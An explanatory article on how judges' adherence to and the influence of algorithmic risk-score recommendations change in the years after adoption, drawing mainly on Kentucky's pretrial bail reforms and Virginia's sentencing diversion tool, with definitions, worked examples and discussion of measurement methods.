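# How human adherence to algorithmic recommendations changes in the years after adoption

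## What does it mean to follow an algorithm, and how is this tracked over years?

Many public agencies and firms give their staff an algorithm's estimate of what is likely to happen in a case, but leave the decision to them. A judge setting bail sees a score for the defendant's chance of missing court. A child protection worker sees one for a child's chance of coming to harm, and a hospital doctor gets an alert that a patient may be about to deteriorate. Staff follow the algorithm in some cases and go against it in others, and how often they follow it can change in the months and years after adoption. An agency that relies on staff to catch the tool's errors, or on the tool to reduce staff errors, needs to know whether staff still use it years later as they did in the first year.

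### From a score to a recommendation

A risk tool is a checklist or statistical model that turns facts about a case into a score of how likely a bad outcome is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that most criminal-justice risk tools rest on old statistical methods. It identifies only one working system, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that used more advanced machine learning. Much of the long-run evidence therefore concerns people who read a short points score, and it may not apply to staff who work with newer AI systems.

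In an invented example, police arrest a man named Ray Tolliver for shoplifting, and a pretrial services officer scores him on a real checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints the checklist in the version Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. Tolliver gets 2 points each for having moved to the area four months ago, a missed court date in a misdemeanor case, a misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug abuse. His other answers add nothing, so he scores 8 out of 24. Scores of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer telephones the judge and reports the category, "moderate", but not the score.

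At this point the judge has a prediction but no recommendation. A recommendation is the action that a policy attaches to a score. In Tolliver's court, the policy recommends release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that choosing the action is a value judgement, because many different recommendations are compatible with the same predictions. If the legislature had drawn its line at 6 points instead of 14, Tolliver would get no recommendation for release with the same score. If he had another case pending, his score would rise by 7 points to 15, which would put him in the high-risk group, for which this policy makes no recommendation.

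Other courts build the recommendation from several scores. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in dozens of American counties use, covers nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record. Officers convert these into scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, with a separate scale for violent arrests. Local officials draw up a grid that uses the first two scores to set a level of supervision. In *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department, a person with a 2 for missing court is at release level 1 if the arrest score is 4 and level 2 if it is 5. Some policies add rules about charges. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a defendant who already had charges pending from two separate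 arrests gets a preliminary recommendation against release before anyone looks up the scores in the grid.

The judge in Tolliver's case can set money bail anyway. According to Albright, the judge need only say a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of jurisdictions with such tools offer the recommendation as advice and generally cannot require judges to follow it. This discretion is useful because judges should weigh more than the scores. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the handbook for courts that adopt the PSA, lists other things to consider, including the severity of the charge, what victims and lawyers report, and the person's job and housing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023)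 explains that bail judges may legally consider such facts only where they bear on the risk of misconduct before trial.

An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, in either direction. Some researchers call the lenient departures "underrides".

### Adherence and influence

The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation; the rest are overrides. The rate depends on which cases researchers count and what they compare the decisions with. Tolliver's court has no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so those cases are left out. Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, compared judges' decisions with the pretrial officer's advice, which could include detention even though the matrix did not. Their rate therefore measures adherence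 to the officer's advice rather than to the matrix itself. Where staff see a score without a recommendation, researchers have to decide which action counts as following it.

Influence is the difference the tool makes to decisions, compared with what the same people would have decided without it. Suppose that the judges of one court would release 80% of low-risk defendants if nobody had ever built the tool. The tool arrives, the policy recommends release for all low-risk defendants, and the judges now release 82%. The adherence rate is 82%, which looks like deference. The influence is 2 percentage points. In another court, judges would release 30% unaided and release 55% once they have the recommendation. They override it in nearly half of all cases, and yet its influence is 25 points. As a formula:

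influence = adherence rate with the tool − share of cases in which the same people would have made the recommended decision without it

The second term can change over the years while the first stays the same. Suppose the first court's adherence rate stays at 82% for five years, but its judges grow more lenient for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, so that unaided they would have released 60% at the start and 80% by the end. The algorithm's influence has then dropped from 22 percentage points to 2.

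A stricter measure looks only at cases where the human and the tool would have disagreed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>]

Here *a* is the final decision, y<sup>AI</sup> the tool's recommendation and y<sup>H</sup> the person's own view. Among 1,000 low-risk defendants in the court with 82% adherence, the judges alone would have disagreed with the recommendation in 200 cases, and it changed their decision in 20 of them, so γ is 10%. In the court with 55% adherence, they would have disagreed in 700 cases, and it changed their decision in 250, so γ is about 36%. Both calculations assume that the tool never turned a judge against a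 release the judge already favoured. γ is undefined when the person's own view matches the recommendation, because nobody can tell whether the person agreed with the tool or obeyed it.

In a laboratory, researchers can ask for a first answer, show the advice and see who switches. In a working courtroom, nobody records the judge's first answer, but it can be estimated from people who decide without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the rate at which an unaided control group disagrees with the AI as the most that advice could increase agreement, then calculates what share of that possible increase occurred. Without such a comparison, researchers have only the adherence rate, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that alignment with an AI does not show how its advice affected people's behaviour. Measuring influence does not show whether decisions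 improved either, because a judge who gives way to a wrong recommendation raises both the adherence rate and the measured influence.

### Time since adoption

An adherence rate of 60% three weeks after the training sessions should be interpreted differently from the same rate six years later, when many of the judges may never have worked without the tool. It is therefore useful to track adherence by time since adoption, the months or years since a tool went into use in a given place. Statisticians face the same issue when hospitals introduce a treatment ward by ward. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) separates calendar time from "exposure time", and gives the example of physicians who get better at a new treatment the longer their ward has used it.

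Averaging adherence by calendar year can hide much of how it changes with years of use. Suppose three counties of equal size adopt the same tool, one each year, and adherence in every county is 70% in the first year of use, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. An analyst who averages over all counties using the tool in each calendar year gets 70%, 65% and 60%, which is half the fall that each county goes through over its first three years of use. The problem is worse with a single court. If its third year of use is 2014, an analyst with data from that court alone cannot separate an effect of long use from an effect of whatever else happened in 2014.

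Influence starts at zero on the day before adoption and can take several paths from there. The figures below are invented, in percentage points.

| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise, then decay | 14 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Steady rise | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Flat | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New jump at each relaunch | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Decay means a fall in adherence or influence after an initial rise. If people learn to use the tool, one would expect a steady rise, like the "learning curve" that *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) mentions for surgery. The jumps in the last row might follow a new round of training, a new version of the tool or an order from a new chief judge.

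All four rows average 10 points, so they would look identical in an evaluation that reports one average over the whole period. The 2021 paper also cites earlier work showing that a model which treats the effect as constant can give biased estimates when the true effect changes with exposure. Sparse measurement can also hide change. Someone who visited the relaunching court only in years 1 and 3 would find 15 points both times and call it stable. Any of these paths can arise because the same people change their habits, or because the staff, cases or tool change.

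### Three ways to measure the change

The most common design is a before-and-after time series. Researchers plot the monthly share of low-risk defendants whom judges release, and use the level before adoption to estimate what judges would have done without the tool. This shows how release rates change over the whole period, but the baseline becomes harder to rely on as time passes. A jump in the month of adoption has few other plausible explanations, but a slow drift in year four could have many, such as new prosecutors, a crime scare or a full jail. It helps to have a comparison group that was not subject to the policy change. Albright, for instance, compares low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation on a known date, with high-risk defendants, who did not. If release rates in both groups drift together, the cause probably lies outside the recommendation. Where several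 places adopt at different dates, an "event study" counts time in each place from its own adoption date.

Economists use a method called regression discontinuity to compare cases just above and below a score cut-off, which doesn't need data from years earlier. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 are nearly identical on paper, but only those with 13 get a recommendation for release. The gap between their release rates measures the recommendation's influence on borderline cases, and researchers can measure it every year. If the gap was 20 percentage points in year one and 5 in year four, the recommendation has lost most of its influence on those cases.

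This measure has two weaknesses. First, in Tolliver's court the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, so the gap combines the effects of the label and the recommendation. Albright deals with this by subtracting the gap that existed at the same cutoff before the recommendation was introduced. Second, the gap can be misleading when tracked over years. Judges who get used to releasing people with 12 or 13 points may start to release people with 14 or 15 as well. The gap would then close, which would look like decay even though the policy's effect on the court was larger than ever.

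The cleanest way to measure a tool's influence is to compare decisions made with and without it over the same period, ideally assigning cases at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and compares the PSA's recommendations with the bail decisions of judges who received them and judges who did not. Crime news and changes in the law affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out. Tracking influence for years, though, requires an agency to withhold the tool from some cases for years. If one judge hears both kinds of case, the judge may also absorb the tool's logic and apply it to defendants who arrive without a score, which shrinks the measured difference.

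In a staggered roll-out, places that adopt the tool late serve as the comparison for places that adopted it early, so no place has to go without it permanently. Once the last place adopts it, no comparison group remains, just as the early adopters reach the long periods of use that matter most here. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that research on courts still needs more longitudinal studies of how overrides change.

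### Habituation, automation bias and nominal oversight

Habituation is one of three terms that recur in explanations of why adherence changes. It means responding less to a signal after many repetitions, as when a nurse silences the fortieth alarm of a shift without looking up.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes people who follow a recommendation even when information available to them would show it is wrong. It contrasts them with people who ignore a tool after seeing that it can make mistakes, a tendency known as algorithm aversion.

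Oversight is nominal when a person still signs off on decisions but no longer changes the ones that should be changed. The adherence rate alone cannot identify nominal oversight, because a judge who has stopped reading the files and a judge who reads every file but finds a good tool wrong once in a hundred cases could both have a rate of 99%.

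## What happened in Kentucky after judges had to consider risk scores?

Kentucky has the fullest record of how judges' use of a risk tool changed over several years. One state agency handles pretrial services in all 120 counties, and since June 2011 state law has required judges to consider a defendant's risk level before setting bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) covers 1,030,732 cases with jail bookings between July 2009 and July 2016, about two years before the law and five years after it. Judges released many more people without money bail at first, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by January 2016.

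### What the law changed

Kentucky passed House Bill 463 after a decade of growth in its incarcerated population. Pretrial officers were already scoring defendants with the checklist that gave Ray Tolliver his 8 points, and they could mention the risk level when they phoned the judge. The law required them to mention it from June 8, 2011. It also made release without money bail the default recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants, as in Tolliver's case, though judges could still override it with a few words on the phone. Officers also had to report the risk level of high-risk defendants, but the law set no recommendation for them.

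The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice. Albright calculates that 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate group, while judges had been granting release without money in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, legislators would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Even judges who trusted the score would therefore have overridden the recommendation often from the first day if they kept to their old standard.

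### The first response

Stevenson found that release without money bail rose in all three risk groups when the law took effect, and rose most where there was a recommendation. The last column below gives each rise as a share of the largest possible rise, which roughly estimates the reliance measure γ.

| Risk level | Before the law | After the law | Rise | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
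| Low | 35% | 57% | 22 points | 34% |
| Moderate | 15% | 31% | 16 points | 19% |
| High | 5% | 7% | 2 points | no recommendation |

Judges often overrode the recommendations from the start. Even when the law had its largest effect, they went against the recommendation for 43% of low-risk defendants and 69% of moderate-risk defendants.

The law also got fewer people out of jail than one would expect from these figures. Across all defendants, release without money rose by 13 percentage points, but release within three days rose by only 4. Many of the people who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. If nothing else changed, only about three in ten of them would otherwise have spent more than three days in jail. In *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk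 defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time.

### Why the recommendation changed decisions

Judges could already hear the risk level before 2011, so it is not obvious why a recommendation based on the same level should have changed so many decisions. Albright's explanation is that it changed what judges stood to lose. A judge who releases someone without money bail may get the blame if that person misses court or commits a crime. A judge who sets bail that the person cannot pay runs less risk of this kind, because nobody can find out what the person would have done outside jail. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

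p<sub>m</sub> × c<sub>m</sub> > p<sub>d</sub> × c<sub>d</sub>

The probability of misconduct if the judge does not require money bail is p<sub>m</sub>, and the cost of that misconduct to the judge is c<sub>m</sub>. The probability that money bail keeps the person in jail is p<sub>d</sub>, and the cost of that detention to the judge is c<sub>d</sub>.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. The judge would bear 10 units of blame for misconduct and 3 for the jail stay. The expected blame is 2 units for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for misconduct with the legislature. If that lowers the judge's share, c<sub>m</sub>, from 10 to 6, the expected blame for release drops to 1.2, and the judge releases the same defendant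 even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

If the recommendation had mattered only as information, it should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in low- and moderate-risk cases than in high-risk cases, from a base of 31%.

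Some of that rise could still have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time in 2011, because officers did not have to report it before then. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. After the law, the label made a difference of 9.9 points at that boundary, only about 2 points more than before. Albright concludes that judges were using the level in about 80% of cases even before the law.

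Comparing defendants with risk scores of 13 and 14 shows the recommendation's effect. Before the law, release without money was 6.5 percentage points more common just below that boundary than just above it, and after the law the gap was 12.7 points. The additional 6.2 points represent an increase of about 40% in release without money, from a base of 16%. After allowing for judges who had not used the risk level before, Albright puts the recommendation's own effect at 30–40%. Release without money also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanor charges who had none of the listed risk factors. Judges could already see that these people were low-risk, so the label can have given them very little new information.

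These results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. Judges would have behaved the same way if they had treated the law as an instruction, or accepted the default to save time on a call that lasted a few minutes. Albright's direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes from other places, such as New York judges who said in court that the law had forced them to release people. The data also cover less than three months before the law took effect, because Kentucky revised its scoring in March 2011, which leaves little evidence on whether the groups were already diverging.

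### The decline

Albright's data end in June 2013 and mainly measure the average effect over the first two years. Stevenson's data run three years longer. Among all defendants, the rate of release without money began to fall almost immediately after the 13-point jump. It rose by a smaller amount in July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), then fell again. By January 2016, four and a half years after the law took effect, more than half of the original gain had disappeared. The rate of release within three days, which had risen 4 points, was below its level before the law by 2015.

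In Stevenson's summary, judges "returned to their previous habits". She told The Intercept (2020) much the same, and Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, described Kentucky judges as overriding the tool's findings. If they are right, much of the decline came from the same judges following the recommendation at first and then doing so less often.

Stevenson's study provides stronger evidence for the claim about the jump than for the claim about judges' habits. She attributes the sudden changes to the law and the new tool but says the causes of the long-run trends are harder to establish. A slow fall in a statewide rate could have come from a changing mix of cases, a different tool or turnover among judges.

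### Did judges return to their old habits?

House Bill 463 itself changed which cases came before a judge, because it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. If police adopted this gradually, fewer and fewer minor cases would have reached judges, and the release rate would have fallen even if every judge kept applying the same standard. Albright excluded the affected offenses and still found a large jump, so the change in policing does not explain the initial response. But that correction covers only the first two years, so it cannot rule out an effect of policing between 2013 and 2016.

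More serious cases would have had a similar effect. If judges saw longer criminal records or more serious charges in 2015 than in 2011, they would have required money more often even if they respected the tool just as much. The figures on release within three days suggest that something besides old habits was involved. In 2015, judges still granted release without money more often than before the law, yet fewer people left jail within three days. Even if judges had gone back to requiring money as often as they used to, release within three days should only have fallen to its old level. Higher bail amounts, poorer defendants or more serious charges could each have pushed it lower.

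The change of tool in 2013 makes the later years hard to compare with the earlier ones. The old checklist required an interview, so officers could score only people who agreed to one and gave information they could verify. The PSA uses court and police records, so officers could score everyone. Kentucky also added the two PSA scores together and sorted the totals into five risk categories instead of three. "Moderate" therefore described a different group of defendants in 2014 than in 2012, and the rise in July 2013 may partly reflect which people the recommendation now covered. The first decline began well before the change of tool, so the new tool cannot have caused it.

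In July 2014, all Kentucky judges also began to receive a warning flag for defendants at higher risk of violence. Even if the flag made judges stricter, it probably explains little of the fall of more than six points, because it applied to only 6% of released defendants when a small group of judges tested it.

Turnover may also have contributed, because some judges who had been through the 2011 reform left the bench before 2016, and their replacements may have treated the recommendation differently. Turnover is too slow to explain a fall that began within months, but it could account for part of the difference between 2011 and 2016. A statewide rate cannot separate the two groups, so researchers would have to follow the same judges through the whole period to measure the effect.

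Kentucky's judges might also have become stricter over these years without the law, in which case the recommendation kept more of its influence than the raw rate suggests. A comparison with high-risk defendants could test this, but Albright makes it only up to June 2013. Extending it past that date would be harder because the PSA changed which defendants counted as high-risk.

Judges' return to old habits probably explains a good part of the early decline. Gradual changes in cases or staff do not easily explain a decline that began almost at once, and they do not explain the rise in July 2013. Both are consistent with judges responding less to the law as it became routine, then responding more for a short time when a new tool arrived. This explanation is less convincing for 2015, when the rate of release within three days was lower than before the reform.

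### Differences between judges

Judges also varied widely around the statewide rate. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the median judge granted release without money to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. In Albright's sample, the average rate for such defendants before the law was 31%. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that many judges ended up close to that earlier average.

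Release rates varied widely between Kentucky counties, even though all of them used the same tool under the same law. The courts of Boyle and Mercer counties had offered release without money at the lowest rates in the state for years, according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Study says Kentucky's 50th Circuit Court has been discriminating against poor defendants*. Blair, an official at Kentucky's pretrial agency, told Arnold Ventures in *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release* that the state had "huge inconsistencies in release rates" between counties before 2020.

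In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to it. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have given judges less political cover in racially mixed places. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different regional trends. The two findings are compatible because a defendant who is required to pay bail may still pay it and leave jail.

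### Why the early figures on crime misled

Adherence can be measured as soon as a judge decides, but it takes much longer to learn what released defendants go on to do, and early figures from Kentucky were too favorable. In July 2014 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the PSA, published *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment*. The foundation announced that Kentucky's judges had reduced crime among released defendants by close to 15% while releasing more people. The share of released defendants with a new arrest had fallen from 10% to 8.5%, and the release rate had risen from 68% to 70%.

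The 8.5% rearrest rate covered released defendants booked between July and December 2013, and some of their cases were still open when the arrests were counted. Those defendants could still be arrested again before trial. The 10% rate covered defendants from the previous four years, whose cases had much longer to finish. If 100 of every 1,000 released defendants are eventually arrested again before trial, and 15 of those arrests happen late in long cases, an early count would find only 85, or 8.5%, even if the tool had changed nothing.

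The foundation left out cases from the first half of 2014 because many were unresolved. It acknowledged in a footnote that the final reduction would probably be between 10% and 15%, but the headline claim used the top of that range.

The comparison of release rates had different flaws. The four-year baseline combined two years before House Bill 463 with two years after it, so a rise from 68% to 70% is weak evidence of the PSA's effect. The 70% figure also came from the six months right after the launch, when release without money had just risen and had not yet fallen back. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) later misstated the result in *Reducing Crime and Unnecessary Detention*, reporting that releases had increased "by 70%", when the foundation had said that the rate rose to 70%.

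Stevenson's results for the 2011 law were less favorable. She found that missed court dates and crime before trial both increased along with releases.

### Release without a judge

In November 2015 Kentucky began a program called administrative release, which let some low- and moderate-risk defendants go home without paying or having a bail hearing before a judge. *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* (Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant, 2024) lists the main exclusions: charges that the courts treat as a public safety concern, violations of probation or a protection order, and any previous failure to appear in court. Each judge could choose whether to allow administrative release until January 2017, when it became mandatory statewide. The program started too late to explain the decline by January 2016 that Stevenson found.

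Mandatory release prevents judges from overriding the recommendation in the cases it covers, and it makes their later adherence rates hard to compare with earlier ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, 40 qualify for administrative release. A judge who decides all 100 cases releases 35 of those 40 without money bail, along with 15 of the other 60, for an adherence rate of 50%. Once the 40 are released automatically, the judge decides only the other 60 cases and releases the same 15. The adherence rate falls to 25%, even though the judge's behavior has not changed and the number of people released without money bail has risen from 50 to 55.

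Money bail remained common in the years after Stevenson's data end, when nearly 60% of cases had it, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. The largest expansion of automatic release came during the pandemic, when the Kentucky Supreme Court widened eligibility on April 14, 2020, to reduce the spread of COVID-19 in jails. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020), which campaigned to make the change permanent, reported that more people went home before trial as a result. Blair thought the changes had also made counties more consistent with one another.

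Court data from July 2022 to June 2024 show how cases ended once the program was well established. In the district courts, which handle misdemeanors and the early stages of felony cases, Christopher and colleagues counted about 236,000 cases:

| How pretrial custody ended | Share of district court cases |
|---|---|
| Release without a judge | 18% |
| Release by a judge without money | 23% |
| Release after posting money or property | 26% |
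| Detention until the case ended | 24% |

Most of the remaining cases moved to a higher court after an indictment. Between the first and second years, release without a judge fell from 19% to 17%, and release by a judge with no money required fell from 24% to 22%. These figures cover defendants at every risk level and record how custody ended, while Stevenson measured whether judges required money when they first set bail. The figures therefore cannot extend her series to show whether judges' adherence kept falling after 2016, recovered or leveled off.

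Kentucky still uses the PSA, according to a presentation by the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026). Staff first check whether a defendant qualifies for automatic release, and judges see only those who do not. The Kentucky Supreme Court has tightened the rules for automatic release three times since the start of 2024, according to *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes 1/1/2025* (Christopher, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2025). In January 2024 it excluded people on supervised probation for a felony, among others. A year later it excluded people charged with the lowest class of felony if they were at moderate risk of both missing court and a new arrest. In June 2025 it excluded the remaining drug charges in that class. From January to July 2025, defendants were released without a judge's decision in about 1,300 of nearly 24,000 felony cases in the district courts.

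## Did adherence also fade in other courts?

Other courts have shorter or less complete records than Kentucky's, and the trends differ among them. In Virginia, a recommendation for lighter sentences had its largest effect in the first two years, while the share of cases in which judges followed it fell slowly over a much longer period. In New York City, judges agreed with release recommendations slightly less often in 2023 than in 2021. Agreement fell steeply in one borough and rose for some cases in another.

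### Virginia's recommendation for a lighter sentence

Virginia uses its tool at sentencing, when judges have to consider punishment as well as the risk of another crime. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, which meant it would need more prison space. Legislators set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built a risk tool to identify whom to divert. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission launched a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002.

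The tool applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses if they have no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer adds up points on a worksheet. In the 2002 version, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations added only nine. If the total falls below a cutoff, the officer ticks a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" beneath the guideline sentence. The alternative is probation or another sentence without incarceration. For someone facing more than a year in prison, it can also be a shorter jail term.

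Virginia judges must justify in writing any departure from the sentencing guidelines, but they do not have to explain why they ignore the risk tool's recommendation. For a low-risk offender, both the guideline sentence and the alternative count as compliance. The state's overall compliance rate has stayed near 80% since fiscal year 2000, but it could have stayed there even if every judge had stopped using the tool.

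### The effect in the first two years

In the working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders on either side of the cutoff. Those just above it, who were not recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the *Online Appendix* to the later journal article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), the difference in sentence length for fiscal years 2003 and 2004 was 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

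Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion. They diverted 16% of offenders who had no recommendation. The 28-point difference overstates the tool's influence, because judges would probably have diverted low scorers more often than other offenders even without it.

The tool also affected people it did not recommend for diversion. After its launch, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, so overall incarceration did not change. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for severity. The gap at the cutoff therefore combines leniency toward offenders just below it with severity toward those just above. Suppose judges would have incarcerated 80% of borderline offenders without the tool, and with it they incarcerate 77% of those just below the cutoff and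 83% of those just above. The gap is 6 points, but only 3 of those points come from judges being more lenient when the tool recommends diversion.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, launched in July 2001, had a similar side effect. Scores above three successive cutoffs raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% and 300%. Offenders just above the lowest cutoff received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it, but average sentences for rape fell about 24% after the launch. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely reason is that a low score gave judges some protection from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. Several judges suggested this to them in interviews, which gives some direct support to Albright's argument about blame in Kentucky.

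Some overrides reflected a disagreement about what sentencing is for. The tool treats youth as a strong sign of risk, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Among offenders with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. If judges had always followed the tool, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. An adherence rate of 44% in the early years therefore does not mean that judges had already lost interest in the tool.

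### How the effect changed over time

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges kept responding to the recommendation by repeating their comparison at the cutoff for overlapping two-year periods (fiscal years 2003–2004, 2004–2005, and so on). The gap in sentence length was largest in the first period and had shrunk by the second. In most periods after that, the 95% confidence interval included zero. They found similar results when they changed the range of scores around the cutoff, and when they measured whether offenders were incarcerated instead of sentence length.

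Neighboring periods share a year, so a moderate drop between them can reflect a larger drop between single years. If the gap was 30% in 2003, 20% in 2004 and 10% in 2005, with equal numbers of cases each year, it would average 25% in 2003–2004 and 15% in 2004–2005, even though it fell by two-thirds from 2003 to 2005.

The size of the decline is less certain. A confidence interval that includes zero does not prove the effect had vanished, and even the early estimate of 23% was imprecise. The appendix figures imply a 95% interval from about 2% to about 45%. If a later estimate were 10% with the same margin of error, its interval would include zero, but the drop from 23% could still be due to chance. A long run of low estimates is better evidence than any one of them, although estimates from overlapping periods share many of the same cases.

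The commission also raised the cutoff by three points on July 1, 2004, the first day of fiscal year 2005. Offenders near the new cutoff had higher scores than those near the old one, so judges may have been less willing to divert them. Stevenson and Doleac report that the change affected too few defendants to measure its effect, so its contribution to the early drop is unclear.

They suggest two reasons for the decline. Judges may have noticed the tool more when it was new and training sessions encouraged them to use it, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. The tool was a weak predictor. In pairs of offenders where only one was later convicted of another felony, it gave that person the higher score only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But judges could hardly have learned this from experience by fiscal year 2005, because the tool predicts new convictions within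 three years and the first people scored statewide had not yet been followed for that long. Fading novelty is a better explanation for such an early drop, though judges may also have decided quickly that the score added little to what they already knew about a case.

The apparent decline in judges' use of the scores should carry less weight than the study's main results. The working paper's abstract mentions it, but the abstract of the journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), does not. The omission suggests that Stevenson and Doleac no longer considered the decline a main finding, though it is not a retraction.

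### The adherence rate fell more slowly

Stevenson and Doleac also measured adherence to the diversion recommendation, using the share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted each year from 1998 to 2017. They describe a "gentle downward trend". Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, give two more figures, one from their own analysis of state data and one from the sentencing commission's summary.

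| Source of the figure | Years | Low-risk offenders diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Doleac | Earlier part of 1998–2017 | 45–50% |
| Sentencing commission | 2005–2010 | About 50% |
| Garrett and Monahan | Fiscal year 2016 | 42% |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Later part of 1998–2017 | 35–40% |

Together these figures suggest a drop of around 10 points that probably did not happen early. The commission reported a steady rate from 2005 to 2010, and in most of those years the gap at the cutoff was too small to distinguish from zero.

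Both findings could be right. Judges may have kept diverting about half of low-risk offenders while also diverting more people above the cutoff. Garrett and Monahan report that 23% of higher-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in fiscal year 2016, compared with 16% in Stevenson and Doleac's study. The difference between the two risk groups would then have narrowed from 28 percentage points to 19, mostly because judges treated higher-risk offenders more leniently. The recommendation could have lost much of its influence with little change in the adherence rate. Alternatively, judges who had become comfortable with diversion may have extended it to people the tool did not recommend.

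Changes in the tool make the long series hard to interpret. The figures before July 2002 come from the pilot version, and Virginia revised the tool again after 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration rates or sentence lengths when the later revision took effect, so it probably did not cause a sudden shift.

The rate also leaves out cases without a completed worksheet. Stevenson and Doleac found a score for only about 70% of the offenders who seemed eligible, though their definition of eligibility was slightly too broad. In fiscal year 2016, the worksheet was missing in about 12% of eligible cases. Written plea agreements were more common in those cases (62%, against 39% where the worksheet was present), and the commission's staff told Stevenson and Doleac that officers were less likely to score people whose plea deal already fixed the sentence. If officers skip the tool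 when it can't change the outcome, the rate will overstate adherence.

Virginia's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* include the tool's recommendation in each case, so researchers should be able to settle the disagreement by calculating the rate for every year using the same definition.

### Differences between Virginia's judges

The decline in the statewide rate is small compared with the differences between judges. Garrett and Monahan found that in fiscal year 2016, judges gave alternative sentences to between 7% and 85% of the low-risk offenders they sentenced. Averages for judicial circuits ranged from 22% to 67%. With differences this large, the statewide rate could fall by several points just because judges who favored diversion retired or heard fewer of the cases.

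Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 of the state's circuit court judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. Fifteen years after the statewide launch, about half said they "always" or "almost always" considered the tool's results, and about a third said they "usually" did. These answers do not suggest that judges had abandoned the tool, although those with no interest in it may have been less likely to reply. Judges could also consider the results and still override them, and about a third said they relied mainly on their own experience to judge risk.

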